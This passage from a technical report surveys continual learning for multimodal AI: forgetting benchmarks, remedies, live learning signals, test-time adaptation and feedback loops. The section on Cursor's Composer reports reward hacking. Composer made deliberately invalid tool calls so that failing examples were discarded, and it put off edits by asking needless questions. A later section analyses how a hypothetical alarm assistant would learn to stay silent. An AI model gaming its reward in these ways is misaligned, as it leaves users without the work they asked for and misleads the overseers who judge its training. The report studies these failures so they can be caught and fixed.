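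Averages can also hide changes in individual cases. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating driving software, examined 12 training runs of one driving planner and found almost no average forgetting in simulated driving. But in 576 comparisons on earlier scenarios, 116 passes became failures and 117 failures became passes. Some of this was chance, because two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. Still, a newly dangerous junction is a serious problem even if improvements elsewhere keep the average unchanged.

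The measured damage also depends on the starting point for the comparison. Right after learning each new group of scenarios, the same planners had a driving score 0.130 below the original checkpoint's. Backward transfer was only −0.007 because it measures changes after that initial drop. A hospital deciding whether to accept an update would need the comparison with the original checkpoint, since that is the version its staff have been using.

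The table of accuracies would need thousands of columns for a large general model. Participants in Kanan and colleagues' seminar noted that evaluating a model can cost more than fine-tuning it and that even expensive tests cover a model's abilities only sparsely. One participant, Joost van de Weijer, reported catastrophic forgetting in image generators even after very small updates.

### Penalties and restricted updates

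Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance Fᵢ measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the old task are to that weight. Researchers usually estimate it by averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to its outputs.

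In the two-weight example, both weights have an importance of 1. With λ = 1, training settles on w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The network then outputs 3 on the old task and 2 on the new one, so it is off by 1 on both. The method scores each weight separately, so it cannot represent that w₁ could rise safely if w₂ fell by the same amount. Tracking every pair of weights would solve the example, but a 9-billion-parameter model has about 4 × 10¹⁹ pairs.

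Even the simpler version must store an old value and an importance score for each trained weight. At 4 bytes per number, a 9-billion-parameter model needs 72 GB for these, in addition to the memory training normally uses. Once the scores are computed, the method needs no old examples, and it doesn't slow responses. However, *Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Mohta, Ak and colleagues, 2025) describes importance scoring across a whole large network as often requiring too many resources to be practical.

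A related approach penalises changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights. During training, a saved copy of the earlier model processes the same inputs as the new model, and the penalty grows as the new model's predictions move away from the old ones. This requires running two models, and it protects old behaviour only on inputs like those in the new data. If the update concerns a camera, that data may contain no speech.

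Hu and Zhou impose a stricter limit on the connecting layer. After each task, they combine statistics on the vectors that have entered each part of the layer and identify the main directions in which those vectors vary. If V is a matrix whose columns are the remaining directions, later training replaces each gradient ∇W with

∇W′ = ∇W V Vᵀ

An old input has almost no component along the remaining directions, so the update barely changes the layer's output for it. In the two-weight example, the old input lies along (1, 1), which leaves the direction (1, −1). Moving the weights in that direction brings them to 3 and −1, which solves both tasks. The method stores a matrix of statistics for each protected part but no old examples. However, unused directions become scarcer as tasks accumulate, so strong protection against forgetting can reduce plasticity.

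### Replay

Replay trains the model on the current task's data, Dₜ, together with a store of earlier examples, M. In the two-weight network, the error then depends on both tasks, so gradient descent finds the weights 3 and −1 without any special penalty.

Replaying a small amount of old data during new training can restore much of the skill a model has lost. *Frozen in Time* (2026) adapts a model of fluid flow, first to simulations of flow around a cylinder and then to laboratory measurements. The model forgot quickly, and the damage to its original abilities varied more than tenfold between datasets. Mixing even a small fraction of the cylinder simulations into the later training largely restored the model's skill on them. The study tried fractions as low as 1%. This is useful evidence from measured physical data, although the old and new tasks were closely related.

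Results with image-and-text models are less consistent. Zhao and colleagues tested O-LoRA, which steers new adapters away from the directions that earlier ones use. Replay raised O-LoRA's final average accuracy across five subjects from 48.3% to 59.4%. But when they trained a plain adapter on a series of more general abilities, replay lowered the final average from 23.8% to 20.5%.

The choice of stored examples may explain some of the variation. At the seminar, Tinne Tuytelaars reported that networks first forget what they learned most slowly, and that choosing which examples to store based on how quickly the network learned them can reduce forgetting.

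Replay leaves response time unchanged but lengthens training and requires storage. One day of uncompressed speech, sampled 16,000 times a second at 2 bytes per sample, takes about 2.8 GB, and video takes far more. Privacy rules may also limit what a hospital can keep. Guo and colleagues note that some methods store a network's intermediate vectors instead of the recordings. The vectors take less space but become less useful if the encoder that produced them changes.

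Christopher Kanan, one of the seminar's organisers, considers computation a tighter constraint than storage. He thinks researchers should aim to maximise the skill a model retains and transfers to new tasks per unit of computation, not to minimise forgetting. That makes sense for a company that already stores its training data and can decide which skills to lose, but less sense for a bedside device that has limited storage and must not lose its ability to recognise an alarm.

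### Separate adapters and routing

Another way to avoid overwriting is to give each task its own adapter and freeze it after training. The system then needs a router to choose which adapter to use for each input. In the two-weight example, the original weights would stay at 1 and 1, and the new task's adapter would add 2 to w₁ only when the router chose it.

Zhao and colleagues' method, MR-LoRA, uses the multimodal model itself to route questions to specialist adapters. The system keeps 20 image-question pairs from each task and trains an extra adapter on them for this routing. For each new question, the model first outputs a letter that stands for a specialist, then runs again with that specialist's adapter to produce the answer.

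Routing mistakes can look like forgetting. With 20 pairs per subject, the router sent 96% of medical questions to the medical adapter, and the final medical score was 62.7%. With 10 pairs, it sent only 69% there, and the score fell to 54.3%, even though the adapter had not changed. Routing mistakes do not always lower the score. On questions that required reading text in images, the router picked the designated adapter only half the time, but the system scored 35.0%, as well as that adapter did alone.

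The first pass of MR-LoRA produces only one letter, but it still has to process the image and the question. For a voice or video system that is already close to its deadline, that extra work could be too much. Mohta and colleagues, who work at Amazon, avoid it by routing each token inside the model. If u is the vector for a token at some layer, W₀ the original weights and BⱼAⱼ the adapter for task j, the layer computes

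h = W₀u + Σⱼ wⱼBⱼAⱼu

The weight wⱼ depends on how well u matches a short vector the system learned for task j. In the main tests, only the best-matching adapter was active for each token. The system needs one pass and can change adapters mid-answer.

Memory use grows with every task. An adapter of 90 million weights takes 0.18 GB, so 100 of them would take up as much space as a 9-billion-parameter model. Smaller adapters use less memory, but the loss in accuracy depends on the subject. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the rank of their adapters from 128 to 8, making them 16 times smaller, accuracy fell by less than 1 point on satellite images and by 5 points on science questions.

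A router also needs a way to handle inputs that match none of its tasks. For each task, Ge and colleagues train a small network to compress and reconstruct typical inputs. If none of them reconstructs a new input well enough, the system falls back on the original model. In deployment, this is safer than always choosing the nearest specialist.

### Layers that update at different speeds

Nested Learning, which Behrouz and colleagues at Google Research presented in 2025, treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Their experimental model, Hope, builds on Titans, the earlier Google design whose memory module changes its weights during use. Hope has a chain of blocks, and block ℓ updates only once every C(ℓ) steps, using the gradients that have built up since its last update:

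θ(ℓ) ← θ(ℓ) − η Σ g(ℓ)

Here g(ℓ) is the block's gradient at one step, and the sum runs over the last C(ℓ) steps. Suppose three blocks update every 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The first can adapt to an unusual speaker immediately. In the third, conflicting gradients tend to cancel out before the block updates, so only lasting patterns have much effect.

Slower updates delay forgetting but can't always prevent it. If the two-weight network trained only on the new example for long enough, w₁ would still reach 3 and its answer to the old example would be wrong. Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on language modelling, reasoning and finding information in long texts, and it outperformed standard designs of similar size. Those tests all used text, so they don't show whether fast and slow blocks would keep speech, images and sensor readings from interfering with one another. The fastest blocks also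 have to train while the system is in use, which takes time away from responding.

The following table compares the costs of these remedies. The memory figures are for a 9-billion-parameter model.

| Remedy | Extra memory | Effect on response time | Old examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | Up to 72 GB during training | None | None |
| Restricted gradients | A matrix for each protected part | None | None |
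| Replay | The stored examples | None | A sample from each earlier task |
| Adapters with routing | About 0.18 GB per task | From a quick comparison of vectors to a second pass | None, or 20 per task in MR-LoRA |
| Layers at different speeds | Accumulated gradients for slower layers | Some training during use | None |

### Results on image-and-text benchmarks

MLLM-CL, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has two tracks. The domain track trains a model on satellite images, medicine, driving, science and finance, in that order, and tests it on questions from the same datasets. The ability track covers reading text in images, mathematics, visual perception and operating software through its graphical interface. In this track, the test questions come from different datasets than the training examples, which is closer to how people use a deployed model.

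All the experiments started from LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. The table gives its percentage accuracy in each domain before training and after the whole sequence.

| | Satellite | Medicine | Driving | Science | Finance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.3 | 28.3 | 15.6 | 35.6 | 62.6 | 34.9 |
| One shared adapter | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.8 | 18.7 | 70.4 | 28.5 |
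| O-LoRA with replay | 76.2 | 51.3 | 36.5 | 42.6 | 90.2 | 59.4 |
| MR-LoRA | 79.9 | 62.7 | 51.9 | 52.5 | 89.7 | 67.3 |

Five rounds of training with one shared adapter left the model with a lower average score than it had before training. MR-LoRA nearly doubled the starting average, but on the ability track it raised the average only from 35.7% to 39.9%. That track included more than half a million training examples for mathematics, which raised the mathematics score by 7.5 points. Preventing forgetting is therefore only part of the problem, because a model can retain everything it learned and still apply it poorly to unfamiliar questions.

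The severity of forgetting also depends heavily on the set-up. For a shared adapter on the same domain track and base model, Mohta and colleagues list scores that average 53.0%, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 28.5%. Differences in training settings, such as the learning rate, could account for the gap. A method's improvement over a shared adapter therefore means little unless the same team ran both under the same conditions.

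Mohta and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to caption photographs, judge whether a picture supports a statement, detect hateful memes and classify films. Ordinary sequential training lowered its accuracy at detecting hateful memes from 65.4% to 52.1%. Its accuracy on questions about charts, which were not part of the training, fell from 72.6% to 48.5%. With token-level routing, its accuracy was 76.8% on hateful memes and 73.1% on charts.

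Training on all four tasks at once gave 78.3% and 68.2%, but required all the data and took 2.7 times as long. The vision encoder and connecting layer stayed frozen throughout, so these results concern forgetting in the language model only.

Hu and Zhou's method, DRAPE, produced some of the strongest results of 2026. It freezes the language model and the vision encoder and trains a small generator for each task. The generator uses the question and image to produce ten extra vectors, which go in front of the normal input. A router picks the generator by comparing the question and image with one stored vector per task. The restricted gradients described above protect the shared connecting layer. Previous methods typically select or combine fixed modules instead of generating vectors for each question.

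On CoIN, a benchmark of eight image-and-text tasks, DRAPE finished with an average score of 67.5, compared with 59.1 for the next best method tested and 29.1 for ordinary sequential fine-tuning. When the system always used the last task's generator, it still averaged 57.7, so keeping the main model frozen probably accounts for much of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning. Routing every input to the correct generator would have raised the score only to 68.2.

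DRAPE's lead was smaller on UCIT, a benchmark of six tasks with less overlap with the model's original training data. It scored 69.4, compared with 66.5 for SEFE and 61.2 for a plain adapter. The plain adapter did better than DRAPE on the last task, describing photographs, by 58.2 to 55.8. No later task could overwrite that skill, so protecting old skills could not help there. Hu and Zhou's comparisons leave out CRAM and their own team's later method ReCAP, and again start from LLaVA-1.5.

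Newer and larger models may forget less. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* cites a study in which pretrained robot-control models resisted forgetting when training included replay, and recovered skills that had deteriorated. The seminar's participants agreed that scale and pretraining change the balance between retention and new learning, but they called for systematic studies of when large models still need special protection against forgetting.

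### Factory sensor data

Feuerriegel's Bosch study covers a much longer period, with five years of data from real factory sensors. Its reduction of more than 40% in cost-related indicators is a difference between learning methods, not a cut in Bosch's actual maintenance bill. The alternatives also included online learning and methods for adapting a model to new conditions.

Feuerriegel combined continual learning with robust optimisation, which trains a model to perform acceptably even when conditions are less favourable than the data suggest. Even with unlimited storage, retraining on all the data after each new configuration would have required much more computation. If each of the 25 configurations produced the same amount of data, it would have meant processing 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 portions instead of 25.

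At Bosch, continual learning did better than training a separate model for each configuration, but on MLLM-CL, separate adapters did best. This is probably because the Bosch task stays the same while the products change, so what a model learns from one configuration helps with the next. The satellite images and financial charts in MLLM-CL have less in common, and their questions need different kinds of answers. For a bedside assistant, it may therefore make sense to share weights across patients' heart-rate traces but keep speech and camera updates separate.

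*InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting defects in images of manufactured products, reports that results depend on the order in which tasks arrive as well as on the detector. A factory can't choose that order. The benchmark uses public datasets, which only partly reflect how products, operations and sensors vary on a real production line.

### Separate tasks and continuous streams

Benchmarks usually mark the boundaries between tasks, and most remedies for forgetting depend on those markers. Elastic weight consolidation computes its importance scores at the boundary, and routing methods create a new adapter there. On a hospital ward, speech, video and sensor readings arrive together but change at different times. A new nurse may have an unfamiliar accent, the room gets darker in the evening, and a technician may replace a sensor mid-conversation. It is unclear which of these changes should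 count as a new task.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) points out that deployed forecasting systems receive neither task labels nor notice that conditions have changed. Its test procedure triggers an update when prediction errors stay high. This works because the true value arrives soon after each forecast, but a conversational assistant often gets no such correction.

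Short benchmarks may also fail to separate good methods from bad ones. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) compares 90 configurations of continual-learning methods. Pilot runs with five tasks barely separated the configurations, so the comparison started at ten tasks and continued to 100 for the most successful ones. MLLM-CL has only five domains and four abilities. The best and worst methods score far apart on it, but a small difference between two good methods is weak evidence of how they would compare after a year of updates.

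CoIN, UCIT and MLLM-CL all combine images with text, but none includes speech or physical sensor readings. Their models also train offline, with correct answers provided and no response deadline. Participants in Kanan and colleagues' seminar judged that current benchmarks are often artificial, and suggested tests based on uses such as personalisation over time, with realistic limits on computation.

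Benchmarks may exaggerate how much a system learning from a continuous stream would forget about common situations. The usual benchmark never returns to an earlier task during training, but everyday conditions recur, such as nightfall or the same nurses coming back on duty. A system that keeps learning therefore gets some replay without storing anything. An alarm that sounds once a year isn't replayed in this way, and a system could lose its response to that alarm while its average accuracy stayed high.

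## What a live system can learn from

Benchmarks for forgetting supply correct answers, but a system in use rarely gets them, so it has to learn from whatever evidence its users and surroundings provide. A learning signal is information produced during use that determines which way an update changes the system. In the earlier notation, the signal may be the feedback r, but an update rule can also compute one from the input x and the output y alone.

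A signal s(x, y) tracks what the developer wants if raising it also raises v(x, y), the value the developer would give an output after a full investigation. The two have to agree on more than the outputs the system has produced so far, because training moves the system towards outputs with a high s, including some it has rarely produced.

### Four kinds of signal

In an explicit correction, a person states what was wrong or supplies the right answer, as when a nurse tells the imaginary bedside assistant that a reading of 90% needs no call. Corrections usually match the developer's aim closely, but they are rare and cover only the mistakes that people notice. Some are wrong or malicious. It may also be unclear how widely a correction applies, since the nurse may mean one patient or everyone with the same disease.

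Implicit reactions are things users do for their own purposes that a system can use as feedback, such as accepting a suggestion, rewriting an answer or silencing an alarm. They are plentiful and require no extra effort from users. However, they reflect what the user noticed and wanted at that moment, so users may react better to a confident but false answer than to an honest "I don't know".

A delayed outcome is what happens some time after an output, such as whether a program still works after a month or a patient falls during the night. Outcomes are often closer to what the developer cares about, but many other things influence them, and it is hard to tell which earlier output deserves the credit. A good output can also prevent the event that would have shown it was needed. If the assistant calls a nurse who stops a patient from falling, the record contains no fall and the call looks unnecessary.

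The system can also generate its own learning signal from its confidence, from labels it writes for its own training data, or from surprise. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that Titans, the Google design described earlier, treats an input as surprising when it produces a large error on an internal recall task. This error tracks novelty better than importance, because a loose sensor can be as surprising as a real emergency.

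### Rewards from accepted suggestions

Cursor has published two accounts of learning from implicit reactions. The simpler one is about Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Cursor trains Tab by reinforcement learning, in which each output gets a numerical score, called a reward, and outputs with high rewards become more likely.

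Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

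To raise the average reward J, training follows the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[s(x, y) ∇log p(y | x, θ)]

Here p(y | x, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ produces output y for input x, and E is an average over inputs and the model's own outputs. Training makes outputs with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. The formula holds only for data from the current model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new checkpoint and collect fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so reactions are plentiful.

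The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. The main gain was fewer unwanted interruptions.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. This loop remains the clearest documented case of frequent weight updates from live use. Jackson and colleagues explain that a simulated coding environment can reproduce the computer quite faithfully, but not the person directing the work. Training on real sessions removes that mismatch.

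Cursor updates its model in five-hour cycles, using software in its editor that records how users respond. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts the responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the new checkpoint before release. Speed matters because the data should come from the model being trained, and Cursor needs large batches because individual reactions are noisy. A single hospital would produce far less data, so it could not simply copy the method.

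Cursor gave different versions of Composer 1.5 to different groups of users in an A/B test. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The measures of edits and follow-ups also resemble the reactions the training rewards. They are good evidence that users responded better to the new version, but weaker evidence that its code was more correct or secure.

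Composer is a coding product, not a multimodal one. Cursor calls the method "real-time RL", but the learning has no response deadline.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Composer did this in two ways, one involving broken tool calls and the other clarifying questions.

Cursor's Composer model calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the chance of success is p. An attempt with valid calls has an expected reward of 2p − 1, while a discarded example counts as 0, so an invalid call has the higher expected reward when p is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting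 invalid calls as negative examples. If an invalid call also gets −1, an attempt with valid calls is better whenever it has any chance of success.

The clarifying questions were harder to deal with because some of them are useful. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer was not penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. The reward did not penalise further questions either, so without intervention the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but it has not published the new formula.

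Tab's reward is also zero for doing nothing. This works as intended because Tab users haven't asked for a suggestion, whereas Composer users have asked for work. Whether a neutral reward for holding back is good design or a loophole therefore depends on what the user expects.

### Whether real users expose gaming sooner

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking but makes it harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each attempted hack becomes in effect "a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better.

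Meeting that condition is the difficult part. The reward failed to meet it in both of Cursor's cases, and users' frustration did not automatically correct the reward. Engineers had to find each problem and rewrite the scoring. In the case of broken tool calls, Cursor's pipeline was discarding the examples that would have shown the failures.

Developers can also catch a model gaming its rewards in simulations. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model, trained in simulated sessions, that began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal. The team noticed this during training and could add rewards to correct it before any customer encountered it.

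Neither account compares how long it took to detect gaming in live use and in simulation, so Cursor's claim is plausible but unproven. It is most convincing for behaviour that annoys people immediately, such as needless questions. Users are much worse at noticing a security flaw in code that appears to work. Longer tasks would provide less feedback, but it may better reflect whether users got the outcome they wanted. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work for hours and users to judge the complete result.

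### Learning from unlabelled input

Camera and sensor streams often bring no human reaction at all. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model during use from such unlabelled data, and its dominant method is to minimise entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. For a prediction that gives probability pᵢ to class i, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Moving a prediction from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.1) lowers its entropy from 0.61 to 0.33 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The entropy formula does not use the correct class, so the reduction is the same whether the favoured class is right or wrong.

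With two classes, the direction of the update is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability of one class and u = log[p/(1 − p)] the model's score in its favour. Then

dH/du = −u p(1 − p)

Lowering the entropy raises u if u is positive and lowers u if u is negative, so every update pushes the model further towards the answer to which it already gives the higher probability.

Minimising the entropy of a model's predictions can still help it adapt. Tent, an influential method from 2021, does this by changing only the small set of weights that rescale and shift values inside the network. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues explain in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) that such updates tighten the groups into which the network sorts its inputs. This tends to classify ambiguous inputs correctly when the groups still match the real classes, but it draws even more inputs into the wrong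 group when new conditions have merged two classes.

Nielen and colleagues trained a model to recognise tumours in tissue images from one hospital and then adapted it without labels to images from other hospitals. The table gives the percentage of images in the normal class.

| New hospital | Truly normal | Called normal before adapting | Called normal after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
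| Hospital 5 | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |

At hospital 4, adaptation brought the predictions closer to the true balance, but at hospital 5 the adapted model missed every tumour. *CAMA* (2026) explains this collapse mathematically. Once a model ranks the same class first for every item in a batch, driving the entropy towards zero forces almost all the probability onto that class. Entropy can also fall without changing any of the model's decisions, because a model can simply inflate its scores (*ZeroSiam*, 2025). For example, multiplying u by 2.6 turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.9.

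To prevent collapse, Nielen and colleagues give an image less weight the more common its predicted class is. If a model classifies 85% of images as normal and 15% as tumours, "normal" images get a weight of 0.59 and "tumour" images 3.33. This prevented collapse in their tests. On a hospital ward, however, emergencies really are rare, so the same weighting could give a few false detections a large influence.

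### When one modality is corrupted

A second modality might prevent such collapses, since a clear picture can make up for noisy sound. Maharana, Mehra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Audio-Visual Continual Test-Time Adaptation without Forgetting*, using a model that classifies video clips from sound and picture. They applied one kind of corruption after another and never reset the weights. The Kinetics50 clips show 50 human actions, mostly recognisable by sight, while VGGSound has 309 kinds of event that depend more on sound. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the best version of the paper's own method in the last column.

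| Clips | Corrupted modality | No adaptation | Tent | Maharana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics50 | Video | 59.68 | 11.31 | 62.75 |
| Kinetics50 | Audio | 69.04 | 70.96 | 71.10 |
| VGGSound | Audio | 24.96 | 1.30 | 30.71 |
| VGGSound | Video | 55.94 | 52.55 | 56.20 |

Tent severely reduced accuracy when the corruption affected the more informative modality. On Kinetics50 with corrupted video, its accuracy fell from 45.55% under the first corruption to 2.00% under the last, which a model could match by always giving the same answer if the 50 classes were equally common. With only the soundtrack corrupted, Tent improved on the original model.

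Maharana and colleagues' method adapts only the layer that combines sound and picture. It stores copies of that layer's weights, together with simple statistics of the inputs they suited. When similar inputs return, it reloads the matching copy instead of continuing from weights that may have drifted. After a long series of corruptions to both modalities in VGGSound, accuracy on the clean clips dropped by only 2.9%, compared with 27.9% for READ, an earlier audio-visual method.

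*Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods. On VGGSound with corrupted audio, Tent scored 4.5%, the unadapted model 25.6%, and the paper's own method, which did best, 37.5%. On Kinetics50 with corrupted video, the three scored 59.4%, 59.9% and 66.7%. Tent did far better here than in Maharana and colleagues' experiment on the same kind of data, probably because Li and colleagues reset the model for each corruption. If so, a short test can miss damage that builds up over a long deployment.

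Adaptation helped less when a modality was missing. Li and colleagues removed the sound or picture from 50 to 90% of the Kinetics50 clips, and the best method raised average accuracy only from 64.9% to 66.2%. Adapting is also difficult when both modalities are corrupted at once. On *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025), which tests this, READ's performance deteriorated and became biased towards one modality.

Li and colleagues decide which modality has a problem by checking whether the sound or the picture disagrees more with the combined prediction. This is reasonable when a camera and a microphone record the same event. But in *Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series*, Mohapatra, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out that an accelerometer and a skin-temperature sensor disagree by design. The same is true of many bedside sensors, so disagreement alone doesn't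 prove a fault.

Mohapatra and colleagues simulated faults in wearable sensors and scored each method by F1, which combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1. The unadapted models averaged 0.64, Tent 0.65 and the best method 0.66. Discarding every suspect sensor stream lowered one model's score on one dataset from 0.92 to 0.68. Their method therefore discards a suspect stream only if the model relies mainly on the others, and otherwise reduces its influence. It also resets the weights after each batch, which keeps errors from building up but prevents the model from learning anything lasting.

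*KROMA* (Tian, Nayan and colleagues, 2026) adapted an object detector that combines cameras, radar and laser range sensors to changing weather, roads and light. In preliminary tests, updates without labels sometimes made the detector worse, which is a further reason for caution. KROMA therefore learns from correctly labelled objects, which amount to a steady supply of explicit corrections. It scored 73.55% on one of the study's main detection measures, 7.67 points above the best alternative. A car on the road would seldom have such labels, so the result shows how much a system could learn if they were available.

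### A video model that makes its own training data

Signals that a system generates itself have worked better for the narrower problem of when to speak, which SPOT-Bench showed to be hard for video models. *EvoStreaming* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-VL, a model built for complete recordings, averaged 283 tokens per turn, even though silence was often the right response.

In one method, a video model makes the data for its own further training. It watches a complete recording and writes questions about it. It then reviews the recording in short segments and marks whether each segment contains the evidence needed to answer each question. A further step turns these marks into a sequence of actions in which the model stays silent until the evidence appears and then responds. The model trains a small adapter on about 1,000 of these sequences.

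Wen and colleagues tried this on five openly available models, using a test that rewards correct, well-timed answers and penalises excessive talking. Overall scores rose by 3.2 to 10.8 points out of 100. Qwen2-VL gained the most, rising from 43.8 to 54.6. Qwen3-VL's output fell to about 10 tokens per turn. On ordinary video tests, the three models checked lost 0.7 to 1.4 points on average. Some abilities declined more. MiniCPM-V 4.5 improved from 14.9 to 39.3 on tasks that required waiting for evidence, but fell from 44.2 to 36.2 on questions about earlier events.

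EvoStreaming probably works better than minimising entropy because its labels contain information the model would not have had while watching live. The model sees the whole recording before it writes the questions, whereas entropy measures only how sure the model already is.

The labels are still imperfect. When two of the researchers checked 50 sequences by hand, 84% of the marks for relevant evidence were right. Wen and colleagues' theoretical analysis estimates that n labels with an error rate of up to ε are worth about

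(1 − 2ε)²n

correct ones, provided that training corrects for known error rates. At an error rate of 16%, 1,000 labels are worth about 460. At 40% they are worth 40, and at 50% they are worth nothing. Wen and colleagues warn that error rates may be high in specialised medical or industrial video, where they recommend adding some expert labels. A bedside camera would probably need them.

Engineers ran this process on existing recordings, so it is not continual learning from use. The models also received only one frame every two seconds in the test. A deployed assistant could apply the same method overnight to the day's video, but its mistakes would enter its next round of training.

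### When outputs shape later training data

A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk learning systems to address this risk. Entropy minimisation creates a very short loop, because a biased prediction leads to an update that makes the next prediction more biased. EvoStreaming creates a longer loop if engineers repeat it, because each version of the model labels the data for the next version. Wen and colleagues ran at most three rounds and caution that repeated training on generated data can amplify errors.

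Other feedback loops involve users. Users can react only to the suggestions Tab shows. If it underestimates how often programmers would accept a certain kind of suggestion, it will show fewer of them and collect less evidence of its mistake. Some randomness in the model's choices helps, because it occasionally produces a suggestion that the model would otherwise withhold. Programmers may also stop giving an assistant long tasks if they find it handles them badly, and the next training batch will contain few examples from which it could improve.

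### Learning from silenced alarms

If the bedside assistant treated every alarm that a nurse silences as false, it would have plenty of data to learn from. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites studies in which intensive-care patients averaged 950 to 987 alarms a day, of which 70.8% were valid and 15.3% false. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a range of 80 to 99% for alarms that are false or clinically insignificant. Different definitions explain much of the gap, because an alarm triggered by a real dip in oxygen is valid but clinically insignificant if the dip corrects itself within seconds and needs no action.

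Nurses silence false alarms, but they also silence true ones once they have seen the patient, and they silence some by mistake. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites evidence that nurses overwhelmed by alarms ignore them or wrongly switch them off.

A silenced alarm may reveal little about whether it needed action. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* reports that only 5 to 13% of alarms lead to a clinical response, so suppose, as an invented example, that 10 out of 100 alarms need action. Nurses silence the other 90, and they also silence 8 of the 10 that need action, after going to the bedside. Of the 98 silenced alarms, 8.2% needed action, barely below the 10% among all alarms. If the assistant treats every silenced alarm as false, it will mislabel 8 of the 10 that needed action.

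Now suppose the developer adapts the simplified Tab reward, with 0.75 for an alarm that nobody silences, −0.25 for one that a nurse silences, and 0 for staying quiet. Suppose also that a pattern of readings signals real trouble half the time, and that nurses still silence every false alarm and 80% of true ones. Only 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the alarms for this pattern would go unsilenced. That is below the 25% threshold, so the assistant would learn to stay quiet even though half of these patients need help. Nurses would then have no alarms to react to, so there would be no further evidence of the error. The number of silenced alarms would also fall, which would look like an improvement.

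A better design would offer separate buttons for "false reading" and "seen, dealing with it". Software could also use the camera and the clinical notes to check whether the nurse adjusted the oxygen or called a doctor in the next few minutes. These actions would distinguish treatment from dismissal more reliably than the patient's later condition would, since successful treatment can make a true alarm look unnecessary. To learn about alarms that the updated assistant no longer raises, the hospital could keep the original alarm rule active and record where it disagrees with the assistant.

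Even the extra button takes effort, and with 400 alarms a day for one patient, a busy nurse may press whichever button is closer. The assistant could instead ask for a reason after a random 5% of silenced alarms, or at most 20 times a day. Random selection matters because nurses who choose when to explain may report mainly the alarms that annoyed them.

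## How behaviour drifts away from what was tested

Behavioural drift is a change in a system's behaviour away from what its evaluators measured. Any change to the system's state, including its weights and stored notes, can cause it. For example, if the imaginary bedside assistant learned from silenced alarms to stay quiet, it might still read every sensor correctly, but it would no longer behave like the assistant the hospital tested.

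Suppose evaluators tested the system in state z₀ and it is now in state zₜ. One way to measure the drift is

D(t) = E[KL(p(· | z₀, x) ‖ p(· | zₜ, x))]

where E averages over a fixed set of inputs x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they move apart. The measure does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. An assistant that has learned to call nurses sooner has drifted too, and someone has to judge whether the change is welcome.

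Data drift is a change in the inputs while the system stays the same. If more patients have lung disease in winter, the assistant will call the nurse more often, but it will respond to any given reading as before, so D stays at zero. Forgetting is one kind of behavioural drift, but behaviour can also drift without any loss of skill.

### Capability and propensity

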